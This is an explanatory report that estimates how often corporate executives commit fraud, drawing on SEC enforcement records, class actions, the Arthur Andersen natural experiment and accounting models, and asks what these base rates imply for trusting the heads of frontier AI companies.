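# How often corporate leaders commit fraud or abuse their power, and what this implies for the heads of AI companies

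## What is being estimated, and why AI companies raise the question

Corporate fraud is deception for gain by a company or the people who run it. Economists, accountants, lawyers and criminologists have tried for decades to work out how common it is, often by counting lawsuits, enforcement actions and corrected accounts at large American companies. Counting is hard because a successful fraud leaves no public trace, and most of the cases that do surface are settled without a court deciding whether anyone lied.

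People now ask the same question about the heads of frontier AI companies, the firms that develop the most capable general AI models. If the technology becomes as powerful as its developers expect, those who control it could gain unusual power over markets, governments and ordinary people. Voters, legislators, investors and employees must judge how far to trust these few individuals, and they have little evidence to use. They can, however, look up how often people in comparable jobs have broken the law or deceived their boards and regulators.

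Some AI companies have encouraged the question themselves. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) quotes Amodei on the "certain randomness" by which a few people came to lead such fast-growing companies. In a January 2026 essay, the subject of Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), Amodei ranked AI companies just after authoritarian governments as a source of risk and wrote that the companies' governance "deserves a lot of scrutiny". In *Our principles*, OpenAI similarly warns that a handful of companies could end up holding power through their control of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

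### The companies and their leaders

Six companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety at the White House in September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. Nvidia mainly sells the chips on which the others train their models, and the other five are chiefly known for developing frontier models. Some lists name SpaceX instead of xAI because the two have merged, as the Chinese business outlet TMTPost noted in *四位掌权者，四种命运*. The table shows who led each company in December 2026. It also shows whether each company is publicly traded, since much of the research on fraud covers only publicly traded companies.

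| Company | Leader | Shares |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman, chief executive | Private; has put off a public offering |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei, chief executive and co-founder | Has filed to go public |
| Google | Sundar Pichai, chief executive; Demis Hassabis heads its AI laboratory, Google DeepMind | Public, through its parent Alphabet |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive | Public |
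| SpaceX (including xAI) | Elon Musk, chief executive | Public |

Chinese laboratories also build very capable models, and their leaders raise the same question under a different legal system.

The heads of AI companies make decisions of great consequence. On one Saturday in September 2026, the four biggest laboratories all endorsed slower development of their models, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that this took nine hours. The decision may be welcome, but few people had to agree to it.

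Outside checks on the group are new. The one-page September accord calls for outside evaluators and independent board oversight, but it relies on the companies to police themselves. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the signatories had until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. Until such auditors report, the public learns about the companies mostly through leaks, journalism and lawsuits. Basu mentioned two examples from a single day's news, a leaked share prospectus from Anthropic and a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz*, a podcast by Klonick, Farrow and Marantz (2026), discusses a 16,000-word New Yorker investigation of whether Altman deserves trust. Lawsuits have also revealed private emails. All of this became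 public because a reporter, a leaker or a litigant had some reason to pursue it, so the company outsiders know most about has not necessarily behaved worst.

### Three outcomes that people run together

"Can we trust the people who run AI companies?" covers at least three different worries, and the evidence on them is very unequal.

One worry is that a leader defrauds investors or customers, for instance by inventing revenue or selling a product that does not work as described. Researchers have measured this outcome most. Investors who lose money have a reason to sue, and lawyers have a reason to help them, so there are large databases of cases.

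Another is that a leader deceives a regulator or the board of directors, which has the legal power to dismiss a chief executive. A chief executive who keeps a failed safety test from the board may breach their duty without committing fraud, and a false statement to a federal agency can be a crime even if nobody loses money. According to Axios's summary, Amodei warned in his January essay that the money at stake will tempt leaders to play down risks and hide alarming test results. There is less data on deceived boards than on deceived investors, because a board that discovers a deception can often deal with it in private.

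The most serious worry is a seizure of political power, which means gaining control of a state by unlawful or illegitimate means, not by lobbying or winning an election. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei cited the East India Company and America's Gilded Age, the era of the late nineteenth-century industrial magnates, as times when companies captured the state or took on some of its functions. He argued that neither governments nor companies can safely have full control of AI, and that each needs checks. No dataset exists for estimating how often technology executives seize political power, but members of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, have put the chance of an AI chief executive becoming dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming that AI itself does not take over.

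One course of conduct can fall under more than one of these headings. If a chief executive hides a failed safety test from the board, and the company then sells shares using documents that describe the test as passed, the chief executive has deceived the board and quite possibly defrauded investors. Neither act confers control of a state. Someone planning to seize power through a company's AI would probably have to deceive the board along the way, but most people who deceive boards want something more ordinary, such as a higher share price or a longer stay in the job. Estimating how often executives would seize power from how often they commit fraud therefore requires further argument.

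### From a base rate to a judgement about one person

A base rate is how often something happens in a defined group over a defined period, such as the share of large American companies that committed fraud in an average year. The group of past cases used to calculate the rate is called the reference class. A prior is the probability someone gives a claim about a particular person or firm before looking at any evidence specific to them. A base rate often makes a sensible prior if the person or firm resembles the reference class, but people disagree about which class to use for the leaders of AI companies.

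Bayes' rule is the formula for moving from a prior to a new probability once some evidence arrives. An invented example shows how it works. Imagine 1,000 companies, of which 50 are committing fraud, so that the prior for any one of them is 5%. The evidence is that the finance chief resigns without explanation. Suppose this happens in a given year at 30% of the fraudulent companies and at 6% of the honest ones. Then 15 of the 50 fraudulent companies lose their finance chief, and so do 57 of the 950 honest ones. Of the 72 companies with a sudden resignation, 15 are fraudulent, or about 21%. In symbols, where the vertical bar means "given":

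P(fraud | resignation) = P(resignation | fraud) × P(fraud) / P(resignation) = 0.30 × 0.05 / 0.072 ≈ 0.21

The resignation has roughly quadrupled the probability of fraud, and the company is still more likely honest than not.

The answer depends heavily on the prior. The same resignation raises a prior of 1% to about 5%, and a prior of 10% to about 36%. Two people can agree on every fact about a company and still have very different levels of suspicion because they started from different reference classes.

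How much a piece of evidence should change the estimate depends on how many times as common it is among the guilty as among the innocent. In the example, this ratio is 30% to 6%, or five. Evidence that is equally common in both groups has a ratio of one and should not change the estimate, however striking it is. The existence of a hostile magazine profile probably has a ratio close to one, because famous executives attract such profiles whether or not they have done anything wrong. A specific document quoted in the profile could have a much higher ratio.

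Leaders' own warnings about concentrated power pose the same problem, because an honest leader might issue them, but so might a dishonest one who wanted to look responsible. Amodei's answer, as quoted by Angelo, is that warning about risks "is not in our commercial interest". If he is right, a cynical leader would be less inclined to give such warnings, so they are some evidence of good faith. They are weaker evidence if they also help to win over regulators and recruits. The same reasoning applies to the published principles of OpenAI or any other company.

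### What a rate of fraud counts

Published rates of fraud can differ several-fold without any real disagreement about the facts, because they count different things.

Prevalence is the share of firms committing fraud at a given time, regardless of when the fraud began. Incidence is the share that begin a fraud in a given period. If two of 100 companies start a fraud each January and every fraud lasts three years, incidence is 2% a year. Prevalence is 6%, because the frauds begun this year and in the previous two years are all still running. Over a decade, 20% of the companies will have begun a fraud, if none does so twice.

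Confusing the two measures can produce large errors. *How pervasive is corporate fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2023) estimates that on average 10% of large listed American firms are committing securities fraud in any year, meaning that they make materially false or misleading statements to investors or omit material facts. This is a prevalence, because the underlying data mark a company as fraudulent in every month of its fraud, so a long fraud counts in several years. Someone who mistook the 10% for the share of firms that newly turn to fraud each year, independently of what happened before, would conclude that about 65% of large companies do so within a decade.

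A rate per firm also differs from a rate per chief executive. Suppose that 10 of 100 companies commit fraud over ten years, that each company has two chief executives in that time, and that the chief executive took part in six of the ten frauds, while more junior managers alone committed the other four. The rate per firm is 10%, but the rate per chief executive is six in 200, or 3%. If each company's founder had stayed in charge throughout, there would be only 100 chief executives, and the rate would be 6%. A few people run more than one company, which lowers the number of chief executives relative to firms. Musk, for example, runs both SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla.

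The hardest gap to close lies between detected and actual fraud. Researchers see only frauds that someone commits and someone else catches. Dyck and colleagues set out the relation as a simple identity, in which F stands for a firm engaging in fraud:

Pr(F) = Pr(F and caught) / Pr(caught | F)

The last term is the detection likelihood, the share of frauds that come to light. If four companies in 100 get caught and half of all frauds come to light, the actual figure is eight in 100. If only a quarter come to light, it is 16. Researchers can count the companies that get caught, but they can't observe the detection likelihood directly, because it depends on frauds that no one has found. Most of the disagreement about how common fraud is comes from different estimates of this likelihood.

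The detection rate also affects how much a clean record should reassure us. Dyck and colleagues estimate that 10% of firms are committing fraud and that about one-third of frauds are detected in normal times. Out of 1,000 firms, 100 would be committing fraud and about 33 of those would be caught, leaving about 67 undetected frauds among the other 967 firms. By Bayes' rule, a clean record therefore lowers the probability of fraud from 10% to roughly 7%. The reduction should be smaller still for a young company, because fraud often takes years to surface and investigators have had less time to find any.

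### What counts as fraud, and why most data record allegations

Misconduct includes fraud, other lawbreaking, breaches of duty and violations of company rules. According to Dyck and colleagues, established legal practice requires misrepresentation, materiality and intent for misconduct to count as fraud.

Suppose a chief executive tells investors that the company has signed a $10 billion contract when it is still negotiating. The statement is a misrepresentation because it is false. It is material if a reasonable investor would care about it, as most would with a contract of that size; a trivial error in the figure would not be material. Intent depends on what the chief executive knew. If a deputy had wrongly reported that the contract was signed, and the chief executive believed it, the statement would still be false and material, but the chief executive would not have committed fraud.

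Rule 10b-5, the main American rule on securities fraud, forbids untrue statements of material fact and also the omission of material facts needed to keep a company's other statements from misleading investors. Dyck and colleagues cite the auction house Sotheby's. After the Justice Department indicted it for price fixing, shareholders sued because the company had not disclosed how much of its revenue came from the arrangement, though its accounts broke no accounting rules. In their earlier collection of cases, 35% of the violations were omissions about some underlying breach of the law. Statistics on securities fraud can therefore include other kinds of lawbreaking.

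The data almost never establish intent. Dyck and colleagues used securities class actions, which are lawsuits on behalf of a company's investors alleging that the company misled them. All of these cases settled before a final verdict. Dyck and colleagues attribute this to the insurance that companies buy for their directors and officers, which does not cover executives whom a court convicts, so an executive keeps the coverage by settling and risks losing it by going to trial. Actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American markets regulator, usually don't establish intent either, because the firms and managers typically neither admit nor deny guilt. Dyck and colleagues therefore describe everything they measure as alleged fraud.

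Counts of alleged fraud can therefore be too high or too low. They include some defendants who did nothing dishonest but paid to end an expensive case, and they miss frauds that nobody discovers or sues over. Dyck and colleagues tried to limit the first error by leaving out of their main set of lawsuits any that a court dismissed or that settled for less than $3 million. This removes many weak claims, but it does not show that the executives in the remaining cases meant to deceive anyone.

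## Enforcement records: how much fraud is caught at large public companies

The United States keeps no official count of corporate fraud. Government agencies publish detailed statistics on ordinary crime every year, but *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, an article in the Texas Law Review, points out that they don't try to measure crime by companies. Researchers therefore rely on four records kept for other purposes.

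### The four records

Since 1982 the SEC has issued Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Releases, which are notices about companies, officers or auditors whom it accuses of accounting misconduct. Dyck and colleagues think nearly all of them concern material violations, because the SEC regards a release as a severe step. However, the SEC lacks the resources to pursue every fraud, and it says on its website that the list of releases is incomplete. One case can also produce several releases. In a report to Congress on the five years to July 2002, the SEC counted 515 enforcement actions over financial reporting from 227 investigations.

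Securities class actions cover a wider range of alleged misconduct because they need not involve a company's accounts. Specialist law firms file suits almost automatically when a share price falls sharply, then search the company's reports for misstatements. Dyck and colleagues argue that these firms are therefore unlikely to miss a chance to expose fraud at a large listed company. The firms also file some suits that have little merit.

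A restatement is a company's correction of accounts it has already published. Restatements are the most common of the four and the weakest evidence of dishonesty. Even if researchers exclude clerical errors, some restatements may come from honest misreadings of complicated rules.

Criminal cases require the strongest proof and are rare. According to *Corporate Crime and Punishment*, federal convictions of companies for all crimes fell to a record low of 99 in 2018, and only 12 companies were convicted at trial from 2006 to 2019. Prosecutors now often settle through agreements that spare the company a guilty plea. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whose data the article uses, found that prosecutors charged individuals in only 34% of the cases settled this way from 2001 to 2014, and most of those charged were junior employees. A large company's criminal record is therefore weak evidence about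 its chief executive.

The same fraud can appear in all four records. A company that invents sales may have to correct its accounts, defend a lawsuit when its shares fall, settle with the SEC and then face prosecution. In the SEC's 227 investigations, 135 companies had also restated their accounts. Adding the rates from different records would count many frauds more than once.

### How much fraud comes to light

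Dyck and colleagues compared several of these measures for American companies with more than $750 million in assets. Between 1997 and 2005, about 1% to 4% of these companies were committing a fraud that later came to light. The figure depends on whether one counts SEC releases, class actions or only the frauds that auditors exposed. Counting restatements instead gave an average of 13%, and the share rose over the period, perhaps because accounting rules became more complex. All these figures measure prevalence and exclude undiscovered frauds, which Dyck and colleagues estimate at two-thirds of the total.

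The stricter records also differ from each other. Dyck and colleagues cite averages of 54 SEC accounting releases and 220 securities class actions a year from 2001 to 2014. The gap is partly due to the SEC's limited budget and partly to class actions over matters other than accounting. The 54 are presumably cases rather than individual documents, since the SEC issued well over a thousand releases in the decade to 2007.

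Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026) gives a newer figure for listed companies of all sizes. From 2012 to 2025, an average of 3.8% of companies on the two main American stock exchanges faced a new class action each year, excluding suits over mergers. This is close to the top of the 1% to 4% range, but it counts every company newly sued in a year, including those whose cases a court later dismissed. If suits fell on companies at random at this rate, about a third of listed companies would face at least one within a decade. A class action alone is therefore weak evidence that a chief executive lied.

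### The counts for 2025 and 2026

The number of class actions has changed little since 2024, while SEC actions against public companies have collapsed.

| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securities class actions | 226 | 207 | 121 (January to June) |
| Of these, related to AI | 15 | 16 | 15 (January to June) |
| SEC actions against public companies and subsidiaries, fiscal years to 30 September | about 80 | 56 | 16 |

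The SEC figures come from a database run by Cornerstone Research, a consulting firm, and New York University. Randall (2026), in *SEC enforcement against public companies hits record low under Atkins*, reports that the 16 actions against public companies in fiscal 2026 were the fewest since the database's records began in fiscal 2010. The previous low was 37. The SEC's standalone actions of all kinds fell much less, by 22%, from 303 in fiscal 2025 (Meharban, Esmaili and Cohen) to 235 in fiscal 2026 (SEC, 2026).

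Almost all the evidence suggests that the collapse reflects a change in enforcement rather than in conduct. NYU Stern's *SEC Enforcement Actions Against Public Companies and Subsidiaries Drop by 30%* shows that 93% of the fiscal 2025 actions came before the SEC's leadership changed in early 2025, which leaves about four for the rest of that fiscal year. Paul Atkins, the new chairman, has said that the agency no longer judges its enforcement by the number of cases. The White House also paused the Justice Department's enforcement of the law against bribing foreign officials, and fiscal 2026 was the first year in the database in which the SEC brought no cases under that law against public companies.

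The decline in enforcement also had other causes. Mondaq's *SEC Enforcement in Financial Reporting and Disclosure Fiscal 2025 Year End Update* warns against reading too much into the early figures, since cases often dip when an administration changes and the SEC had lost many staff. A government shutdown then delayed work in late 2025. But activity stayed low well after the shutdown ended, and Brattle's *Q3 Numbers Refine Picture of SEC Enforcement Trajectory* (2026) concludes that the decline is structural. Part of it began under the previous chairman, Gary Gensler. Cornerstone Research's *SEC Accounting and Auditing Enforcement Activity Plummeted in Final Year* (2025) reports that accounting and auditing cases fell 46%, to 45, in fiscal 2024.

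Even without a change of policy, the 2026 count would be a poor measure of behaviour in 2026, because cases take years to build. A company that began a fraud this year would probably not appear in the SEC's figures until late in the decade, if at all.

The 121 class actions filed in the first half of 2026 were 30% more than in the previous six months but only 6% more than in the first half of 2025, so the increase is easy to exaggerate. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) gives a separate count of 118 by the consultancy NERA. Annual totals also change for reasons unrelated to fraud. They fell from 412 in 2017 to 218 in 2021, almost entirely because federal suits over mergers dropped from 198 to 18.

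Suits about AI have become more frequent, with nearly as many in the first half of 2026 as in all of 2025. Some allege "AI washing", which Insurance Journal (2025) describes as exaggerating or falsifying a company's AI capabilities. Cornerstone's category is broader. Seven of the 15 suits in 2026 concerned the development of AI, and most of the others concerned data centres or hardware. The 15 suits made up 13% of filings, excluding merger suits, but 73% of the fall in market value that Cornerstone attributes to those filings. That fall is the drop in a company's total share value when the alleged truth came out, so the 73% mostly reflects the very large size of the companies sued and doesn't measure what investors lost to fraud. The counts also don't show that companies lie more about AI than about other things, because nobody has counted how many companies make claims about AI.

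### How often the chief executive is involved

*Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and colleagues, 2010) is the best-known study of who takes part in accounting fraud. COSO, a body sponsored by five American accounting and finance associations, commissioned it. The researchers read all 1,759 accounting releases that the SEC issued from 1998 to 2007. They left out corrections of honest errors and kept the 347 companies that the SEC alleged had breached the main anti-fraud provisions, which generally require intent. For each company, they gathered accounts, shareholder documents and press coverage, and followed events until two years after the SEC's last release.

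The typical company was small, with median assets of $93 million before the fraud began, and three-quarters of the companies had less than $674 million. Most would therefore have been too small for Dyck and colleagues' sample. The median fraud involved about $12 million and lasted two years, although the group also included Enron and WorldCom.

The SEC named the chief executive in 72% of the cases where it named anyone, the finance chief in 65%, and at least one of the two in 89%. But those named include people whom the SEC accused only of lesser violations than fraud, and most of those named neither admitted nor denied the accusations.

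Far fewer faced criminal punishment. Prosecutors indicted 21% of the chief executives within the two-year period, and courts convicted 64% of those indicted, or about 13% of the total. For finance chiefs the figures were 17% and 75%, again about 13% of the total. The SEC named chief executives more than five times as often as courts convicted them. Some of those not convicted were presumably innocent, while others may have been guilty of something that prosecutors couldn't prove or chose not to pursue. A few convictions may also have come after the two years ended.

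An earlier COSO study, *Fraudulent Financial Reporting* (Beasley, Carcello and Hermanson, 1999), covered 1987 to 1997. It identified nearly 300 companies in SEC fraud cases and examined about 200 of them in detail. The SEC had named the chief executive in 72% of cases, the same share as in the later study, even though the companies were much smaller, with median assets of about $16 million. This suggests that the figure is not specific to one decade. But both studies relied on cases that the SEC had chosen to bring, so any bias in its choices would affect both. The share of cases naming the finance chief rose from 43% in the earlier study to 65% in the later one, but the studies can't show whether finance chiefs had become more dishonest or the SEC more interested in them.

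The proportion of cases that involve the chief executive is lower in the SEC's report to Congress. The SEC charged 111 chief executives in 227 investigations, so at most 49% of the investigations led to charges against a chief executive. The report included audit failures and reporting violations that involved no fraud, and it counted only people whom the SEC had charged. The proportion therefore depends a good deal on which cases are included and what counts as involvement.

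### Why these shares do not apply to all companies

The 72% figure is the share of SEC accounting fraud cases that name the chief executive, not the share of chief executives who commit fraud. Suppose the SEC brings such cases against 20 companies out of 1,000. On the COSO figures, it would name about 14 chief executives, or 1.4% of the 1,000, and courts would convict about three, or 0.3%. The figures don't cover the other 980 companies, some of which may have undetected fraud.

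Even this calculation assumes that large companies resemble the mostly small ones in the COSO studies. The chief executive of a company with $93 million in assets may know every important customer and see every large contract, but at a company a thousand times that size, division managers can invent sales without the chief executive's knowledge. Beasley and colleagues also acknowledge that the SEC may favour cases it expects to win and may pursue top executives more often than their subordinates. Either tendency would affect the share of cases in which it names the chief executive.

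### Repeat offenders

*Corporate Crime and Punishment* finds that repeat offending by public companies rose steeply between 2001 and 2018. It counts a company as a repeat offender if prosecutors charged it more than once in that period. Repeat offenders were much larger than companies that offended once. Their fines were twice as big on average but tiny relative to their assets or workforce, and the article suggests that such companies can treat fines as a minor expense.

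Size could explain part of this even if large companies are no less honest than small ones. American law holds a company responsible for crimes its employees commit in the course of their work, and a company with 200,000 employees has far more chances to offend than one with 2,000. Two prosecutions ten years apart may also involve different chief executives and unrelated parts of the business, so a repeat record is better evidence about a company's controls than about its current chief executive's honesty.

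The same article found that reports of misconduct rose through most of the 2010s while prosecutions declined. Banks reported more suspicious transactions involving their own insiders, consumers complained more about financial companies, and the SEC received more tips from whistleblowers. The article notes that large rewards for whistleblowers and growing awareness of the complaint system could account for some of the increase. Still, the increase is further evidence that enforcement can fall without any improvement in conduct.

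### Missing frauds and weak lawsuits

The records miss frauds that nobody discovers, and they contain little about companies whose shares don't trade publicly. No share price falls when a private company's deception comes out, so the usual trigger for a class action is missing. We can therefore infer very little about the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic from the lack of such suits for most of the companies' history. Lawsuits against startups form a separate record. The four records may also miss cases in which leaders deceive a board or a safety regulator.

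Even at listed companies, class actions depend on a fall in the share price. In the first half of 2026, the median company in these suits lost 23% of its value when the alleged truth emerged. A chief executive may therefore never be sued for lying if the shares keep rising, and may well be sued over an honest forecast if they later crash.

This is why many people suspect that a large share of the suits are weak. Juries seldom decide them. Three securities class actions reached a verdict in the first half of 2026, but no year since 2009 had seen more than one such trial. One jury found Elon Musk liable for false or misleading statements about the number of fake accounts on Twitter. Another cleared the oil company Exxon, and the third cleared an investment firm and two executives in a case about the vaccine maker Vaxart. Three verdicts are too few to show how many suits have merit, and the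 cases that reach a jury are not typical.

The filter that Dyck and colleagues used to exclude weak suits can exclude justified ones too, because a court may dismiss a suit when the investors lack access to the documents that would prove it. It can also let weak suits through, because a company may pay well over the $3 million cut-off to settle one if a trial would cost more.

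## Estimates of the fraud that is never caught

Researchers can estimate how many frauds stay hidden by finding an event that suddenly made discovery more likely at some companies, then checking how many more frauds came to light there. Dyck and colleagues used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, then one of the five largest American audit firms.

Andersen audited Enron, the energy company whose false accounts were exposed in late 2001. Suspicion soon spread to Andersen's other clients, which made up about a fifth of large listed American companies. They all had to hire new auditors, who had good reason to search their accounts. Reporters and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) also searched these companies for similar fraud. For about two years, these companies faced far more scrutiny than others because Andersen had been their auditor.

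### The Andersen comparison

Dyck and colleagues compared 353 former Andersen clients with 2,404 other companies, all with more than $750 million in assets. They counted only misconduct that began before the end of November 2001 and came to light between then and the end of 2003. Executives who started a fraud before that date could not have foreseen the extra scrutiny, so it can't have deterred them.

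The published totals imply that auditors exposed seven frauds at former Andersen clients, or 2.0% of those companies, and 14 at the other companies, or 0.58%. If the scrutiny exposed every such fraud at the former Andersen clients, and such fraud was just as common at the other companies, then 2.0% of the others were also committing it but only 0.58% were caught. That gives a detection likelihood of 0.58/2.0, or 0.29.

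In symbols, the share of companies caught is the share committing fraud, Pr(F), multiplied by the chance that a fraud comes to light. Writing this once for each group and dividing gives:

Pr(F and caught | other) / Pr(F and caught | Andersen) = [Pr(F | other) × Pr(caught | F, other)] / [Pr(F | Andersen) × Pr(caught | F, Andersen)]

If fraud was equally common in both groups, the two Pr(F) terms cancel. If the scrutiny exposed all the fraud, the last term is 1. The right side is then the chance that an ordinary company's fraud comes to light, which researchers can calculate because they can observe both quantities on the left.

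The estimated total, including hidden fraud, is the share of companies caught divided by this likelihood. The table shows the results for four kinds of record. "Caught" is the share of large companies that, in an average year from 1998 to 2005, engaged in misconduct that was later discovered.

| Measure | Cases in the comparison | Detection likelihood | Caught | Estimated total, using the measure's own likelihood | Estimated total, using 0.33 |
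|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud that auditors exposed | 21 | 0.29 | 0.8% | 2.8% | 2.5% |
| Restatements, without clerical errors | 168 | 0.34 | 13.5% | 40% | 41% |
| Securities class actions | 63 | 0.47 | 3.4% | 7.2% | 10% |
| SEC accounting releases | 59 | 0.52 | 2.6% | 5.1% | 8% |

The 0.33 in the last column is the best estimate of Dyck and colleagues, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 0.45. They pooled restatements with the frauds that auditors exposed, because new auditors are best placed to find these. Their two main results, which depend on this estimate, are that in an average year 10% of large companies were committing alleged securities fraud (interval 7% to 14%) and 41% were misreporting their accounts (interval 30% to 55%). The 41% may include trivial cases, which they had no good way to remove.

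### Why it is a lower bound, and when it would not be

The extra scrutiny probably missed some frauds, which is why Dyck and colleagues call their estimate a lower bound. By one estimate they cite, about a quarter of the clients that changed audit firms kept the same partner, who had moved from Andersen to the new firm. If the scrutiny exposed only 80% of the frauds at former Andersen clients, the true detection likelihood would be about 0.27, and the 10% estimate would rise to almost 13%. Scrutiny also rose everywhere after Enron, which narrows the gap between former Andersen clients and other companies and makes normal detection look better than it is.

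But the bound holds only if Andersen's clients were no more likely to commit fraud than other auditors' clients. If they were one and a half times as likely, part of the gap would reflect worse conduct, the detection likelihood would be about 0.5, and the 10% estimate would fall to about 7%.

Dyck and colleagues tested this assumption by comparing the two groups on eight indicators for 1998 to 2000, including lawsuits, SEC releases and two statistical scores that accountants use to flag suspicious accounts. Andersen's clients were not significantly worse on any of them. They restated their accounts somewhat more often, 16.4% against 13.7%, but a gap of that size could easily be chance. Other researchers had found more earnings manipulation among clients of Andersen's Houston office, which was close to Enron, so the team also matched companies within Texas and again found no difference.

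They then repeated the comparison for 2004 to 2006, when the special scrutiny should have faded. If Andersen's clients had simply been more prone to fraud, or in industries where fraud is easier to detect, they should still have been caught more often. The difference disappeared for restatements and SEC releases. For class actions the ratio was 0.63, which is not significantly different from 1, but with only 53 cases the test could easily have missed a real difference.

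The assumption looks reasonable on this evidence. The small number of companies is a bigger worry. The estimate of 0.29 for frauds that auditors exposed depends on seven companies, and two fewer would have raised it to about 0.41. Leaving out communications and transport companies doubles the 0.29 to 0.59. The estimate for restatements is much steadier, staying between 0.30 and 0.40 whichever industry or region is removed.

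The detection rate of 0.33 therefore comes mostly from restatements, which supplied 168 of the 189 cases. A cautious new auditor may insist on correcting a judgement that the old one accepted in good faith, and the comparison would count this as hidden misconduct coming to light. The headline 10% is the share of companies caught through lawsuits, divided by a detection rate based largely on restatements. Using the detection rate from lawsuits alone, 0.47, gives 7%.

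The lower rate is arguably better. New auditors would struggle to discover an undisclosed price-fixing deal, for example, so 0.47 is probably too high. But choosing one rate over the other changes the estimate by almost a third. The published interval doesn't reflect that difference, because it accounts only for chance variation in the detection likelihood and treats the assumptions as correct.

Dyck and colleagues also ran the comparison on 7,553 listed companies with less than $750 million in assets. The detection likelihood was similar for restatements, at 0.42, but fell to 0.29 for class actions. Lawyers have less to gain from suing a small company, so more of its frauds probably stay hidden.

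### An old sample and a broad definition

The 10% estimate covers companies between 1998 and 2005. People often quote it in the present tense, and Dyck and colleagues encourage this by calculating what fraud cost investors in 2021. They estimate that fraud destroys 1.6% of the value of listed companies' shares each year, which comes to $830 billion for the 2021 stock market. The calculation assumes that the rate of fraud had not changed since 2005.

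The period also includes the dot-com boom and bust. Dyck and colleagues sensibly chose it to cover a full business cycle, but it is only one cycle, and an unusual one. Assuming the same likelihood of detection throughout, their estimate of securities fraud is 14.6% for 2000 and 2001 and 7.0% for 2004 and early 2005. Which estimate to use today depends on whether one thinks the present is more like the height of the boom or its aftermath.

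Even that choice is complicated. *Corporate Fraud and Business Conditions* (Wang, Winton and Yu, 2010) found that, among companies that went public between 1995 and 2005, fraud became more likely as investors grew more optimistic about an industry, but less likely when optimism was extreme. Winton explains in the Carlson School of Management's *The Relationship Between Corporate Fraud and Investor Optimism* that companies with no revenue could sell shares in the late 1990s without falsifying their accounts, because investors would buy the shares anyway.

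Congress tightened the rules in the middle of the sample period. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 strengthened audits and increased penalties for executives, and the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 added large rewards for whistleblowers. Dyck and colleagues say they cannot tell whether Sarbanes-Oxley reduced fraud. The share of companies committing securities fraud that was later exposed fell after 2001, but either the law or the end of the boom could explain the drop.

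*Everlasting Fraud* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives a reason to expect that reform would reduce fraud without ending it. In its model, a regulator benefits most from investigating the company whose accounts have become least reliable. Meanwhile, managers at other companies face less risk of being caught and become more willing to cheat. Once the regulator catches the worst offender, that company has little to gain from cheating for a while, the regulator moves on, and fraud builds up again. Using data from 1999 to 2017, which cover both reforms, the paper estimates that companies' fraud levels converge again within about six quarters of a detection.

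The model fits the data fairly well, including a detection rate of 0.7% to 0.9% of companies per quarter. But Fang and colleagues designed it to explain why fraud persists, so its prediction that fraud persists is weak evidence that fraud continued at the old rate. The model also concerns how much fraud companies accumulate and doesn't provide a new figure to replace the 10% estimate.

The 10% estimate depends on the definition of fraud as much as on the dates. It includes allegations settled without proof of intent and failures to disclose some other offence. If such failures made up 35% of cases, as in the team's earlier collection, removing them would leave between 6% and 7% of companies. Failing to disclose an offence is often serious misconduct, but the 10% is not the share of large companies that invent revenue.

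### Models of what executives hide

Other researchers have tried to estimate hidden misconduct without a natural experiment. About 4% of listed companies restate their earnings each year, and Zakolyukina (2018), in *How Common Are Intentional GAAP Violations?*, notes that this could mean anything from 4% of companies misstating them to all companies doing so. (GAAP is the set of accounting rules that American companies must follow.)

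Zakolyukina avoided this problem by modelling the decision to cheat. In her model, the chief executive gains from a higher share price and can raise it by overstating earnings. Each year, old misstatements reverse and the chief executive chooses new ones, knowing that discovery may bring dismissal and a loss of wealth. She then searched for the chance of detection and the size of the penalty that would make the simulated restatements, pay and share prices match those at real companies from 2003 to 2010. To focus on deliberate misstatement, she treated misstatements of serious matters, such as when a company records revenue, as more likely to be intentional.

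She estimates that the chance of detection is 2.95% a year, or 13.9% over five years (1 − (1 − 0.0295)⁵). With detection this unlikely, 60% of the chief executives misstate earnings at least once, and between 2% and 22% start doing so in any given year. The misstatements inflate their companies' share prices by about 2% on average.

This implies a far lower rate of detection than the Andersen comparison does. At 2.95% a year, it would take more than 13 years for a third of misstatements to come to light. Part of the difference is that Zakolyukina tried to isolate intentional misstatements, while the restatements in the Andersen comparison include honest mistakes, which companies have less reason to hide. Part may also come from the model, because its estimate of hidden cheating is based on what a calculating person would do when the expected penalty is small, and some chief executives presumably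 would not misstate earnings even then.

The estimates have also changed between versions. *Measuring intentional manipulation*, an earlier version of this work, put the share of manipulating companies at around 63% and the probability of detection at 9%. Dyck and colleagues cite 73% and 6%. The finding that a majority manipulate has held across these revisions, but the detection rate is clearly less certain than a figure as precise as 13.91% suggests.

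The 60% is the share of chief executives who ever misstate earnings, so it should be higher than the share who do so in any one year. Most of the misstatements are also small. Cheynel, Cianciaruso and Zhou (2024), in *Fraud Power Laws*, examined 1,173 restatements from 2005 to 2021 that probably corrected deliberate manipulation. The largest 20% accounted for 92% of the total amount misstated. They argue that managers often begin with a small fraud and enlarge it as they become confident that nobody is checking properly. If so, a small misstatement is a warning that a larger one may follow. But a count that gives it the same weight as Enron's fraud is a poor measure of how much damage executives do.

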